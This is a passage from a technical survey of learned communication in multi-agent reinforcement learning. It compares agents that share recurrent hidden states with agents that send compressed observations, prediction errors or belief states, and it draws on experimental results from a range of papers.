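Both methods did much worse with more agents, but the messages may not be the only cause, since each agent also had more possible answers to choose from. The game also suits averaging, because counting treats every message alike. Attention could imitate an average by giving all messages equal weight, so it probably scored lower because it was harder to train, which is consistent with its slower learning.

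On the larger images in Das and colleagues' image search task, attention did better than averaging when the four agents' targets differed, succeeding 85.8% of the time compared with 82.4%. When all four agents sought red, both methods succeeded 89.5% of the time.

### Recurrent states in systems of 2025 and 2026

Recent systems still send recurrent states, but change how the memory is trained or when it is sent. *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Katz and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem that reward alone may teach a network to forget facts that only its teammates need. Agents send their gated hidden states, as in IC3Net, and receivers weight them by attention. During training, each agent must also predict its teammates' movements and future rewards from its hidden state, and a central controller supplies the correct answers. Performance improved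 by 16% on average across a pursuit game and simulated football. The designer doesn't have to specify a message format, but must choose which facts the memory should keep.

*When to Communicate* (Kaman, 2026) replaces IC3Net's learned gate with a rule. Each agent converts its hidden state into eight probabilities and sends a message to another agent only if the two agents' probabilities differ by more than a threshold. With ten predators on a 20×20 grid, the best of four thresholds gave 42% success, against 31% for IC3Net. On a smaller grid, IC3Net did slightly better than the rule at every threshold. The rule also requires each agent to know the others' probabilities from the previous step, so those numbers have to reach it even when the rule blocks a message.

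Kaman's version of IC3Net needed about 75 steps on the large grid, far more than the 52.4 that Singh and colleagues reported for IC3Net and close to the 76.5 they reported for CommNet. Kaman attributes the difference to unreported tuning in the original work. However, Das and colleagues had reached 41.7 steps by adding TarMAC's attention to IC3Net, so the size of IC3Net's advantage on this task remains unclear.

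Other recent work uses a separate step to turn the hidden state into a message. In *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one output of a recurrent network gives the message, and another determines both the agent's move and whether it transmits. *Learning Multi-Agent Communication Protocol* (2026) uses several rounds of communication before each action. In every round, agents encode their hidden states as messages, a learned function determines who sends to whom, and the receivers update their states.

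The older designs still perform inconsistently as baselines. *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) compares several methods on a task with three levels of difficulty. TarMAC earned positive rewards only at the easiest level, where communication mattered little. At the two harder levels, only CommNet and the paper's own method, MARC, succeeded. But on a combat map from the game StarCraft II, CommNet's agents settled on a poor strategy and lost one of their units, even though they exchanged messages.

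## Why an agent's private memory can fail as a message

A hidden state encodes both what the agent has observed and what its policy needs, as *Network Topology and Information Efficiency of Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) explains, so it seems like a natural message. But training arranges that information for the agent's own network, which can cause five problems for a receiver. A system may have any one of these problems without the others.

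### Facts the sender doesn't need

Suppose robot A always delivers to bay 2, while robot B can use either bay. A's camera shows whether the door to bay 1 is open, but A drives the same way in both cases. If A's network learns only from how well A's own actions turn out, remembering the door doesn't improve its training reward. The memory has a fixed size, so training tends to fill it with facts that do affect A's actions, such as the position of the next parcel. When A sends this memory to B as a vector, it contains little or no information about the door.

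A shared reward alone doesn't fix this. The team loses points when B drives to a shut door, but standard training methods attribute the loss to A's actions. They make A's memory more useful to B only if a training signal also comes back through the message.

Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, show that what an agent's memory holds depends strongly on the choices it can make. They trained recurrent agents to make soup in the game Overcooked with partners who differed in speed at two subtasks, and let each agent decide which subtask its partner worked on. They then fitted linear probes, single-layer models trained to recover a given fact from the hidden state. The probes could recover the partner's speeds, and did so better as the episode went on. In a second version, agents met the same range of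 partners but could not assign the subtasks. Probes did much worse on these agents' hidden states, even worse than on those of agents trained with only one partner. The memory of such an agent would be of little use for telling a third robot how fast its partner was.

Some recurrent agents barely use their memory. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (2026) examined a task in which each of two agents sees the other's goal and can send it over a wide channel. Everything relevant was available at every step, and the agents reacted only to their current input. In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025), a learning agent worked with two partners that repeated fixed cycles of actions from a random starting point, so it could predict them only by remembering what they had done. Recurrent agents did learn to use their memory in this task, and their actions depended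 much more on their hidden states than in an earlier experiment where agents could rely on a convention.

### Arbitrary coordinates

Even if the door is in A's memory, B has to know where. Let d be +1 if the door is open and −1 if it is shut, and let g be +1 if A's goal is bay 1 and −1 if it is bay 2. One agent stores (d, g). Another, equally good agent stores (g, −d). A receiver that has learned the first agent's code reads the first number as the door and the second as the goal. With the second agent, it gets these results:

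| True door d | True goal g | Vector sent (g, −d) | Door as read | Goal as read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | (+1, −1) | +1, right | −1, wrong |
| +1 | −1 | (−1, −1) | −1, wrong | −1, right |
| −1 | +1 | (+1, +1) | +1, wrong | +1, right |
| −1 | −1 | (−1, +1) | −1, right | +1, wrong |

If all four cases are equally likely, the receiver is right about the door half the time, which is no better than guessing, and it never gets both facts right. Yet the vector contains both facts in full, so the mutual information between message and world is as high as it can be.

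Reward can't prevent this. Write the first agent's state as h and the second's as h′ = Rh, where R is the matrix that turns (d, g) into (g, −d). If the first agent's next layer computes Wh, the second agent's can use the weights W′ = WR⁻¹, and then

W′h′ = WR⁻¹Rh = Wh.

In a network with the common tanh units, which output numbers between −1 and 1, one can reorder the units and flip their signs without changing the agent's behavior, as long as the connected weights are changed to match. The original and altered agents store the same information in different codes, but they take the same actions and earn the same reward, so training for reward does not favor either code. Two units allow 2! × 2² = 8 equivalent codes, and 128 units allow more than 10²⁵⁰.

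In *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*, Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) measured the damage within single agents. They split agents that drove a simulated racing car into an encoder, which turns images into a vector, and a controller, which turns the vector into actions. They joined one agent's encoder to the controller of another agent trained on the same task from a different random seed. The hybrids scored 175 on average, and 822 after the researchers fitted an affine map (a matrix plus a constant vector) from one agent's vectors to the other's.

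So the codes held much the same content in different coordinates. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes a general pattern in which networks with similar data and objectives learn similar relationships but express them in incompatible coordinate systems. *R3L* (2024) avoids the need for translation by describing each observation by its similarity to a fixed set of reference observations. That method scored 781 in the same driving test.

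A simple map isn't always enough. In a lunar landing game, the fitted map raised the average score from −413 to 19, but intact agents scored 221. Ricciardi and colleagues suspect that a small mismatch is enough to send the lander off course. Fitting the map also requires pairs of matching observations, one for each encoder. Two robots that have just met in a warehouse may have no such pairs, which is part of the wider problem of unseen partners.

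### A code that moves during training

If A and B train together, B can learn A's coordinates. But A's memory changes with every update to A's network, including updates that only improve A's own driving. Suppose the code drifts gradually, so that A stores

(d cos θ + g sin θ, g cos θ − d sin θ),

with θ growing from 0° to 90°. This starts as (d, g) and ends as (g, −d). A's own later layers can adjust to each small change. If B keeps reading the sign of the first number as the door, it is always right until θ reaches 45°. Beyond that point the sign follows g instead, and B is right half the time. Real drift is less regular than a rotation, but B has to keep relearning the code in the same way.

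Drift is especially harmful when agents learn from stored experience. Many algorithms save past steps in a *replay buffer* and train on them repeatedly. A stored message reflects the code A used when sending it, and that code may have changed since. Ahilan and Dayan (2020) address this in *Correcting Experience Replay for Multi-Agent Communication* by replacing each stored message with the one the sender's current policy would produce from the same stored observation.

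Ahilan and Dayan tested the correction on a task where a speaker sees which of five coloured landmarks is the target and a listener has to go there. Agents reliably reached only about four of the five targets without the correction, but they reached all five more often with it, and many runs improved in sudden jumps. Ahilan and Dayan suggest that the correction let the listener exploit a better message before the speaker unlearned it. An earlier remedy for stale experience, which gives the network that evaluates actions the number of the current training iteration, didn't help.

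The speaker in this experiment had no memory and composed its messages from the current observation, so unstable codes are a problem for learned messages in general. The correction takes more computation when the sender has memory, though, because recomputing a recurrent sender's message at step 50 means running its current network over the first 49 steps as well.

*SCALE-COMM* (Abouelyazid and Hammad, 2026) lists unstable codes among the practical obstacles to learned communication, along with "dialects" that don't carry over between agents. Its system trains the message encoder before the policy and compares the encoder's output with that of a second encoder, whose weights are a slowly moving average of the first one's. However, the agents don't pass messages to each other while they act, so the reported improvement in warehouse coordination doesn't show that a receiver would understand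 the more stable code.

### One vector with two uses

End-to-end training deals with the missing facts by letting the receivers' errors shape the sender's memory. If L_A is A's loss and L_B is B's, the gradient at A's hidden state becomes

∂L_A/∂h + ∂L_B/∂h.

The two terms can conflict. For example, a memory might hold a single number, h = d cos θ + g sin θ, where training chooses θ. A needs the goal g to act, and B needs the door d. If both read h linearly, the smallest possible mean squared error is cos²θ for A's estimate of g and sin²θ for B's estimate of d. These errors add up to 1, so any change in θ that helps B hurts A by the same amount.

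A nonlinear reader could recover both facts. If h = 2d + g, the four cases give 3, 1, −1 and −3, which can be told apart until noise or rounding blurs them. A memory of 128 numbers can also hold far more than a memory of one. The conflict therefore matters most when the memory is small, as in the coupled bottleneck that Canesse and colleagues describe. A separate message output, as in DIAL, eases the conflict, but that output is still computed from the same memory.

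A message can also contain information that the sender computed only to choose its own action. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019), pairs of agents played simple games in which each sent a message and chose an action. The researchers replaced every message with a random one before delivery, so that no communication was possible. The messages the agents sent still correlated with their own actions as strongly as before. This correlation disappeared when the researchers retrained the agents with separate networks for messages and actions, so it had come from the layers that the two shared. A designer who finds A's plans in A's messages therefore can't conclude that A's network learned to communicate them.

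### Facts that return to their source

An agent's hidden state also contains traces of the messages the agent has received. Suppose robot A has a camera that is right 80% of the time, and it shows the door shut. A now puts the odds that the door is shut at 4 to 1, while B, which has seen nothing, has even odds. Each robot sends its belief to the other and multiplies its own odds by the odds it receives, which is correct if the evidence behind them is independent.

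After one exchange, both robots have odds of 4 to 1, as they should. In the next exchange, B sends A's own evidence back to it, and A sends B evidence that B has already counted. Both now have odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. A third exchange brings them to 256 to 1, or 99.6%. Neither robot has looked at the door again, so the chance that the original glance was wrong is still one in five.

An agent that receives another's hidden state can count the same evidence twice, because the state mixes old and new evidence into the same numbers, with no labels. Reports of observations avoid this if they carry a label such as "robot A, step 5", because the receiver can discard a report it already has. CommNet's average leaves out the receiver's own state, but from the second round onwards the other agents' states already include what the receiver sent. Sukhbaatar and colleagues compare a version of CommNet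 in which agents receive messages only from their neighbours to *belief propagation*, an algorithm for combining evidence across a network. Standard belief propagation leaves out of each message whatever came from its recipient, but evidence can still return by a longer route if the network contains loops.

Agents that train together may learn to discount echoed information, at least while the number of agents and rounds stays the same. However, *Network Topology and Information Efficiency of Multi-Agent Systems* warns that broadcast hidden states tend to become redundant as teams grow.

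Messages that depend on earlier messages also complicate training. To correct a stored message, Ahilan and Dayan must first correct the messages its sender had received, and so on back along the chain. Their correction is exact when the communication links form no loops, so that no message can come back to its sender.

### A controlled test from 2021

*Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders* (Lin, Huh and colleagues, 2021) compares hidden states with observations as messages, while holding most other things fixed. The agents had identical network designs but separate weights, and each learned from its own experience, with no central critic and no gradients from other agents.

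In their method, a convolutional network first turns the agent's current image into 128 features. An encoder compresses these into a message of ten binary symbols, which allows 1,024 different messages. A decoder then tries to rebuild the 128 features from the message, and training reduces the squared difference between the original features x and the rebuilt ones x̂:

L = ‖x − x̂‖².

The message therefore has to describe what the agent sees, even when what it sees doesn't affect its own actions. The other agents receive the message one step later. Each listener feeds the incoming messages and its own image features into a recurrent policy, which learns from reward how to use them. The speakers don't need to share a code, because a listener can learn what each speaker's symbols mean.

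Lin and colleagues used three tasks:

- In the image game, each of two agents sees a picture from one of ten classes. After five steps of messages, each has to name a class, and both get the full reward of 1 only if both pictures are classified correctly.
- In the door task, two agents on a 10×10 grid earn a reward of 1 if the red door opens before the blue one. If the blue door opens first, the episode ends with nothing. Each agent sees only a 3×3 area.
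- In the search task, three agents look for a goal among 25 obstacles on a 15×15 grid, each with a 7×7 view. The measure is the number of steps until all three arrive, so lower is better.

The comparison included three ways of fitting the policy's internal state into the same ten-symbol channel. One added a layer that converted the state into symbols. Another shrank the policy network's last hidden layer to ten numbers so that the state would fit. The third kept the full-sized layer but sent only its first ten numbers. Other agents sent the whole layer as continuous numbers, without the channel limit. The averages below come from ten random seeds, with 100 test episodes each.

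| Message | Image game, reward | Door task, reward | Search task, steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.082 | 0.123 | 169.0 |
| Symbols learned from reward | 0.099 | 0.174 | 184.8 |
| Symbols learned from reward, with added incentives to send and use information | 0.142 | 0.729 | 158.0 |
| Policy state through an added layer | 0.107 | 0.382 | 188.3 |
| Policy state, shrunk to ten numbers | 0.129 | 0.714 | 160.0 |
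| Policy state, first ten numbers only | 0.092 | 0.739 | 228.6 |
| Full policy state, continuous | 0.346 | 0.912 | 111.1 |
| Autoencoded observation | 0.348 | 0.984 | 103.5 |

Autoencoded observations did best on every task. The cut-down states helped on the door task but brought little or no benefit in the image game. In the search task, agents that received the first ten numbers of each other's states took about 60 more steps than agents with no messages. The 95% confidence intervals for the two groups don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The unhelpful messages probably acted as noise in the listeners' input.

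Two of the five problems probably contributed. Ten numbers taken from an arbitrary position in a layer may miss most of what the layer encodes, because training doesn't force the important facts into those ten positions. Shrinking the whole layer to ten numbers lets the message include everything in it, but leaves the sender with only those ten numbers to act on.

Sending the full state, however, worked nearly as well as the autoencoder. The difference is clear only on the door task, and on the other two the confidence intervals overlap widely. The listeners learned to use each other's states even though they had separate weights. In this test, sending memory worked well, and the failure came from squeezing it into a small channel. Lin and colleagues treated the full state as an "upper bound" and presented their contribution as reaching similar performance with short, discrete messages. At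 32 bits per number, a 128-number state takes 4,096 bits, compared with 10 for the autoencoded message.

The test didn't include an autoencoder trained to compress the policy state into ten symbols, so the results don't separate the value of observations from the value of learning a good compression. The tasks also suited observations, because an agent that sees an open red door can report it at once and rarely needs to pass on something it saw long ago.

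To improve the autoencoded messages, Lin and colleagues also added a recurrent network that took the autoencoder's output and learned from reward what to send. Performance fell in the image game and the door task and stayed about the same in the search task. Training for up to a million iterations didn't help, and neither did alternating between autoencoder training and reward training, freezing one part while the other trained. They argue that learning became unstable because speaker and listener now had to discover a code together by trial and error. With the autoencoder alone, the speaker's code has its own training objective from the start, and only the listener has to explore.

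The paper names two limits of its method. The method assumes that all agents have the same network design and autoencoder loss, and it sends whatever the agent sees, relevant or not. Later work on observation encoders addresses the problem of relevance.

### What hidden states do contain

The strongest argument for sending hidden states is that receivers can learn to read them when all the agents train together. CommNet's low collision rate at the traffic junction and the full-state result above are both examples. Probes also show that hidden states contain more than the agent's own next move.

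Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018), in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, studied three agents that had to cover three landmarks, one each, without exchanging messages. Each agent saw the positions of the landmarks and the other agents. Its network had two hidden layers of 128 units and no recurrence, so its hidden state depended only on the current observation. The researchers recorded 4,000 episodes and trained a linear probe to predict, from one agent's hidden state, which landmark each agent would end up at.

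The probe's first results were misleadingly good. The agents had developed favourite landmarks, so the probe could score well by always giving the same answer. Matiisen and colleagues therefore shuffled the order of the agents in each training episode, which prevented fixed habits. The probe then identified the other agents' goals from the first hidden layer with 50–70% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing, and was above chance from the first time step.

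The same probe did worse on the raw observation, from which the network computes its hidden layers. The first layer had therefore made the goals easier to read, an example of how a receiver could gain usable information from a hidden state.

Accuracy fell again in the second hidden layer, which is closer to the action, and was at chance in the output. So a designer who sends hidden states also has to choose which layer to take them from. Lin and colleagues used the last layer before the action, which may have put the cut-down states at a further disadvantage.

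A probe can learn to read an agent's memory more easily than a receiver can, because the probe trains on thousands of examples labelled with the right answer, while a receiver usually learns only from the reward. Matiisen and colleagues also found that their agents had adapted so closely to each other that they often failed with unfamiliar partners.

### Recent tests of shared memory

Sagirova, Kuratov and Burtsev (2025), in *SRMT*, tested whether sharing memories improves on keeping them private. Each agent writes its memory vector to a common store at every step, and every agent uses attention to read from it. In the main task, two robots start in rooms on opposite sides of a narrow corridor and have to swap places without blocking each other. The figures are the share of episodes in which both arrived, under three reward schemes:

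| Reward scheme | Shared memories | Same design, private memories |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for moving towards the goal and reaching it | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Penalty for each move | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Reward only at the goal | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The advantage depends partly on which design is used for comparison. RATE, another design with private memories, scored 1.0, 0.6 and 0.9. Scores under the movement penalty also varied widely between runs.

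A second task depends more directly on communication. One agent has to turn left or right at the end of a maze, and only a stationary agent has the hint about which way is correct. The moving agent succeeded 90% of the time when the agents shared memories and 40% when they didn't. The stationary agent's memory kept the hint through several updates even though that agent had no use for it, so memory doesn't always drop information that only the receiver needs.

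All agents in *SRMT* share one set of weights, which removes the problem of mismatched coordinates. Sagirova and colleagues didn't test agents that shared observations instead, so their results show that sharing memory can work better than not communicating, but not that it works better than sharing observations. Raw observations can also make poor messages. In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents that sent them did worse than every variant that communicated in language.

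*Dreamer-CPC* (Takayama, Yoshida and Taniguchi, 2026) comes closer to a direct comparison. Each agent has a world model, which maintains a memory and learns to predict the agent's observations and rewards, and the agent builds its message from this memory. The alternative method, IPPO-CPC, builds messages from the current observation alone. In both methods, a message is either one symbol chosen from 20 (at most about 4 bits) or four symbols each chosen from 5 (at most about 9 bits).

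On CatchApple, a new task where observations go missing for some steps, the agents with memory-based messages earned 4 to 5 times as much reward. Memory ought to help here, because at those steps even the agents' combined current observations don't determine the state of the world. Memory-based messages also did better on a simpler task, in which a stationary agent sees where a reward is and another agent has to dig for it.

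These messages were about as short as the ones in Lin and colleagues' test, so a small channel doesn't necessarily stop memory from working as a message. The training differed in ways that address several of the problems above. The memory is trained to predict what the agent will observe, which favours keeping facts that don't affect the agent's next action. The messages are also trained to help with these predictions, so reward isn't their only training signal. No gradients pass between agents, so training a receiver can't change the sender's memory to suit the receiver.

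However, it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the messages. The agents with memory-based messages also used a different learning algorithm from the IPPO-CPC agents, practising in imagined episodes that their world models generated. A fairer comparison would give both groups the same world model and vary only the source of the message. Takayama and colleagues did include agents that had world models and shared their observations, but they claim an advantage only over IPPO-CPC and agents without messages.

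## Messages built from observations

The ten-symbol messages in Lin and colleagues' test described what the sender saw, and reward did not shape them. Other systems also build messages from observations, but they process those observations to different degrees. A robot can send its raw sensor readings, a compressed version of them, only the part it failed to predict, or an estimate of the world built up over many steps.

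| Message | Loss that trains it | What the receiver needs |
|---|---|---|
| Raw observation | None | The layout of the sender's sensors and, for relative readings, the sender's position |
| Compressed observation | Error in rebuilding the observation | The encoder's code |
| Prediction error | Error in predicting the next observation, and in rebuilding the difference after compression | The code, and some idea of what the sender expected |
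| Belief or world-model state | Error in predicting unseen facts or observations | The code, which agents usually get by sharing weights |

### Raw observations

If robot A reports an obstacle two metres ahead, robot B can use the report once it knows A's position and heading. A doesn't need to learn anything to send it. But if every robot in a team of ten sends its readings, B receives nine sets at every step, and most of them may be irrelevant to its task.

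Guan, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Multi-agent Communication via Self-supervised Information Aggregation*, therefore put all the training at the receiving end. In their method, MASIA, each agent broadcasts its current observation, and a shared encoder uses attention to merge the observations into one vector z. Two losses train this encoder, in addition to the reward. The first is the error ‖g(z) − s‖² when a decoder g reconstructs the true state s from z, and it encourages z to be complete. The second is the error when another network predicts z several steps ahead from the current z and the agents' actions, and it favours features that help predict what happens next. The simulator must supply the true state, but only during training.

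MASIA did as well as or better than the methods it was compared with, including TarMAC, on four benchmarks. Two of the tests were StarCraft battles in which a scout has to tell the others where the enemy is. Cutting the agents' sight range from 9 to 6 or 3 in one of these battles did not reduce MASIA's performance much. But MASIA needs a channel that can carry every agent's full observation to every other agent.

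### Compressing a whole team's observations

Lin and colleagues trained their encoder while the agents were learning a task, so it learned mostly from the observations that task led them to make. Jayalath, Morad and Prorok (2024), in *Generalising Multi-Agent Cooperation through Task-Agnostic Communication*, train the encoder before there is any task. They define an environment as a world and the rules by which it changes, and a task as a goal within that world. Their method has three steps.

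1. Collect observations without using a reward. In the image-based simulator, agents act at random for a million steps. In the simpler one, Jayalath and colleagues draw observations uniformly from the range of possible values.
2. Train an autoencoder on the sets of observations that the whole team makes at each step.
3. Freeze the encoder's weights, and train new policies that take its output as an input.

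The autoencoder has to cope with teams of any size. It gives each observation xᵢ a key kᵢ, which later lets the decoder separate it from the others, and computes

z = λ(n) + Σᵢ ψ(kᵢ) ⊙ χ(xᵢ),

where ψ and χ are learned networks, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and λ(n) encodes the number of observations n. Because z is a sum, its length does not depend on n. It was 72 numbers in the simpler simulator and 256 in the image-based one. The order in which the observations arrive makes no difference either. The decoder first estimates n from z, then recreates the keys and uses each one to extract an observation. Training reduces the average difference between the original set and the rebuilt one.

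In use, each agent collects the observations of all agents within range, adds its own, and runs the frozen encoder on them. Its policy then chooses an action based on the resulting vector, ŝ, and the agent's own observation, which it needs separately because ŝ describes the team without indicating which member is reading it.

The fixed length therefore applies to the policy's input, not to the messages the agents send, which are still observations. For camera images, a second autoencoder first compresses each image to 128 numbers, and a robot could run that step before sending.

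### What the two theorems guarantee

The first theorem of Jayalath and colleagues shows that learning converges to a local optimum of the expected reward under three assumptions: the team's pooled observations determine the state of the world, the decoder can rebuild those observations from ŝ with zero error, and the agents learn by a policy gradient method that meets the conditions of a 1999 convergence theorem (including bounded rewards and suitably shrinking learning steps). Because ŝ determines the observations and the observations determine the state, a policy that reads ŝ is in effect reading the state, and the 1999 theorem covers that case.

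The proof assumes that a single controller picks every agent's action. In the experiments, each agent picks its own action and learns with PPO, a standard algorithm, so the guarantee applies to an idealised version of the system.

No real autoencoder has zero error, and the second theorem deals with that. Let V(s) be the expected future reward from state s. Assume that the policy and V are both Lipschitz continuous, which means that a small change in the input can change the output by at most a fixed multiple. Call that multiple K for V, and let ŝ = s + ε. Then

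|V(s) − V(ŝ)| ≤ K |s − ŝ| = K |ε|.

Jayalath and colleagues conclude that imperfect reconstruction reduces reward by at most K times the reconstruction error. If K is 10 and the error is 0.02, for example, the loss is at most 0.2. If the pooled observations don't determine the state, the same bound applies to the error in estimating the observations.

I would not lean on the constant, though.

The inequality compares one value function at two nearby inputs. But a policy that reads a slightly wrong state at every step can lose a little value each time, and over an episode those losses may add up to more than K|ε|. The bound is also weak where K is large, which is where a tiny difference in what the agents see decides the outcome.

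### New tasks, larger teams and anomalies

To test whether the frozen encoder could be reused, Jayalath and colleagues trained policies for three tasks on top of it. They compared these agents with a second group, which used a frozen encoder of the same design that had learned from reward on a related task, and a third group that had no messages.

| New task | Task that trained the comparison encoder |
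|---|---|
| Circuit: two cooks walk round a circuit to reach pots and ingredients | Cooking in a cramped kitchen |
| Discovery: two of four agents must stand close to a target | Flocking around a moving target |
| Pursuit-evasion: agents with limited sight catch a fleeing target | Discovery |

Over five random seeds, the encoder trained without reward led to the best policies on all three tasks. In the cooking task, agents with the reward-trained encoder barely improved on their starting score, and agents without messages stopped improving after about a million steps. In Discovery, neither comparison group learned anything useful, while agents with the reward-free encoder kept improving until about ten million steps. The reward-trained encoders had also been trained for longer, at 6.4 million steps for cooking and 12 million for the other tasks.

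The experiment doesn't include a comparison with messages trained from scratch on the new task, which would show how much reuse lowers performance, or with policies that read every agent's observations without the autoencoder. The results therefore support only the claim that reusing a reward-free encoder is better than reusing a reward-trained one or sending no messages.

The team-size test used Discovery. The encoder was trained on teams of one, two and three agents, and new policies then learned to use it in teams of four, five and ten. These policies clearly beat agents without messages in teams of four and five, and did so by a smaller margin in teams of ten.

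The reconstruction error can also serve as an alarm. Jayalath and colleagues set a threshold at the average error during pre-training plus three standard deviations. The error stayed below it for teams of three but exceeded it for teams of four and five, and for a kitchen in which one cook's observations were replaced by random noise. The teams of four and five were still cooperating well, so an alarm doesn't necessarily mean that the agents are failing. Because the errors were averaged over the last ten rounds of policy training, they don't show how quickly a robot would notice a person walking into the warehouse.

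### What can change without new messages

If the warehouse switches its robots from delivering parcels to counting stock, messages trained on deliveries may leave out what is on the shelves, because no delivery depended on it. A message trained to describe the warehouse still includes this information, as far as its length allows, so only the policies have to be retrained. Robots can also change policies one at a time, or run different ones, without changing how the others interpret messages. Because the weights are frozen, the code cannot drift during training.

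The code is still tied to the environment and its sensors. To reuse the flocking encoder in Discovery, Jayalath and colleagues had to make the observations match by cutting the number of distance-sensor rays from 15 to 12 and filling a redundant position entry with zeros. Random exploration also leaves gaps in the training data. A robot that drives at random rarely completes a delivery, so the encoder is trained on few observations of a loaded robot at a bay. Jayalath and colleagues suggest exploration driven by curiosity, which seeks out rare states.

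Another way to make messages reusable is to train one encoder by reward on several tasks at once, as Zhu, Dastani and Wang (2026) do in *Learning Communication Skills in Multi-task Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The encoder treats each observation as a list of entities, such as teammates and opponents, and averages over the list, so messages have the same length in every task. An added loss makes the sender's actions predictable from its messages. In StarCraft, simulated football and a third environment, the method beat multi-task methods without messages and single-task methods with them. But the designer needs the tasks and their rewards in advance, a requirement that random exploration is meant to avoid.

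### Compression by agents that share nothing

In MARL-CPC, from Yoshida and Taniguchi (2025), in *Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the sender does the compressing. Each agent has its own weights and its own reward. Its encoder Q turns its observation xᵢ into one symbol mᵢ from a small set, and its decoder P rebuilds xᵢ from the symbols of all the agents together, m. Agent i maximizes

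Jᵢ = E[log P(xᵢ | m)] − KL(Q(mᵢ | xᵢ) ‖ P(mᵢ)).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalizes the difference between the distribution over symbols and a fixed prior, which in the experiments made all symbols equally likely. Summed over the agents, these objectives give a lower bound on the log-probability of everything the team observes, which is why Yoshida and Taniguchi treat the joint message as an estimate of the state. Lin and colleagues' method is the special case without the second term, in which each decoder reads only its own agent's message.

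In MARL-CPC, gradients from the reward never reach the encoder, so a sender learns informative messages even if it gains nothing by sending them. In one test, two agents each choose left or right and earn 1 for the correct choice and −0.1 for the wrong one. Only one of them can see which is correct. If the other guesses, the pair earns 1.45 on average. Agents that learned their messages from reward did about as well as agents without messages, while MARL-CPC came close to the maximum of 2. MARL-CPC also did better in a digging task like the one Takayama and colleagues used, where the stationary agent that sees the reward never earns anything itself. Replacing the trained agents' messages with random symbols or zeros lowered performance in both tasks, which shows that the receivers were using them.

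Reward-trained messages did work when both agents had to be right to earn anything, but learning took longer and the final score was lower than with MARL-CPC. MARL-CPC therefore helps most when the sender has no stake in the outcome. It assumes that the sender's designer is willing to train the sender to be informative. Yoshida and Taniguchi exclude direct competition, where a designer might prefer a sender that stays silent or lies.

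### Sending only the surprise

Most of what a robot sees, its partner could have guessed. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Communicating Unexpectedness for Out-of-Distribution Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, have each agent predict its next observation from its last observation, its last action and the messages it had received. The agent then subtracts what it actually sees,

xₜ = ôₜ − oₜ,

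and an autoencoder compresses the difference into a message. The size of xₜ is the loss for the predictor, and the error in rebuilding xₜ is the loss for the autoencoder. (The subtraction uses a random 64-number projection of the observations, not the raw readings.)

A message that carries only the difference between what agent A observes and what it expected is hard for agent B to interpret on its own. The difference is zero whether A expected the door to be shut and finds it shut, or expected it to be open and finds it open. B can tell the two cases apart only if it knows what A expected.

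Lee and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated warehouse where obstacles move every thousand steps and two robots see only the tiles next to them. After training, the robots had a short time to adapt to a warehouse with extra delivery points, and to one with shelves pushed towards the walls. The figures are shelves delivered per episode, averaged over five runs.

| Messages | Training warehouse | Extra delivery points | Shelves moved |
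|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.16 | 2.04 | 1.34 |
| Learned from reward | 2.12 | 2.04 | 1.33 |
| Prediction errors | 2.21 | 2.04 | 1.25 |
| Half of each | 2.51 | 2.29 | 1.45 |

Neither kind of message helped by itself, but a combination with the same total length of ten numbers did. In Lee and colleagues' explanation, the prediction errors show the receiver what has changed, and the reward-trained half shows it what matters for the task. That may be right, but the agents using the combination also trained with a bonus for random exploration five times as large as the other agents' bonus. Because rewards are so rare in this task, the larger bonus could account for some of the gain.

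### Beliefs and world-model states

At the most processed end, the message is a piece of the agent's memory, and the training loss makes that memory describe the world. BEPAL, the method of Huang and colleagues that trains gated hidden states to predict facts the agent cannot see, belongs here. Its loss is

L = L_RL + λ L_aux,

where L_RL is the usual reinforcement learning loss and L_aux is the squared error of the predictions, added up over agents and time steps. At the traffic junction, agents had to predict each car's location, identity and next action. The network that makes these predictions serves only in training, so BEPAL adds no computation in use.

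In one episode of the pursuit game, such a message improved a predator's estimate of the prey's position. At step 3 no predator had seen the prey, and predator 2's estimate was far off. By step 5 predator 1 had seen the prey and broadcast its own hidden state, and predator 2's estimate had moved towards the true position, although predator 2 still could not see the prey. By step 7 the estimate was nearly correct.

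Huang and colleagues compared BEPAL with TarMAC, where every agent broadcasts to all the others, and with MAGIC, where messages travel along a learned graph:

| Test | BEPAL, broadcast | TarMAC | BEPAL, graph | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving prey, steps to capture (lower is better) | 20.9 | 38.9 | 24.3 | 32.2 |
| Busy traffic junction, success | 64% | 19% | 83% | 46% |
| Football, success | 86% | 31% | 63% | 20% |
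| Warehouse, reward | 14.11 | 0.04 | 13.27 | 12.29 |

The warehouse agents first imitated a hand-written teacher, and TarMAC's score collapsed once the teacher was gone. Huang and colleagues also found that performance was better when prediction errors were smaller (rank correlations between −0.54 and −0.94 at the junction and in football). In the pursuit game, at least, the data points for this comparison were training episodes. Agents improve at both prediction and play as they train, so such a correlation is weak evidence that better beliefs caused better play.

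The knowledge transferred to a larger map. Agents trained on a 12×12 grid with ten obstacles needed 54.6 steps to find a stationary prey on a 20×20 grid with twenty obstacles, about the same as agents trained on the larger grid (55.2).

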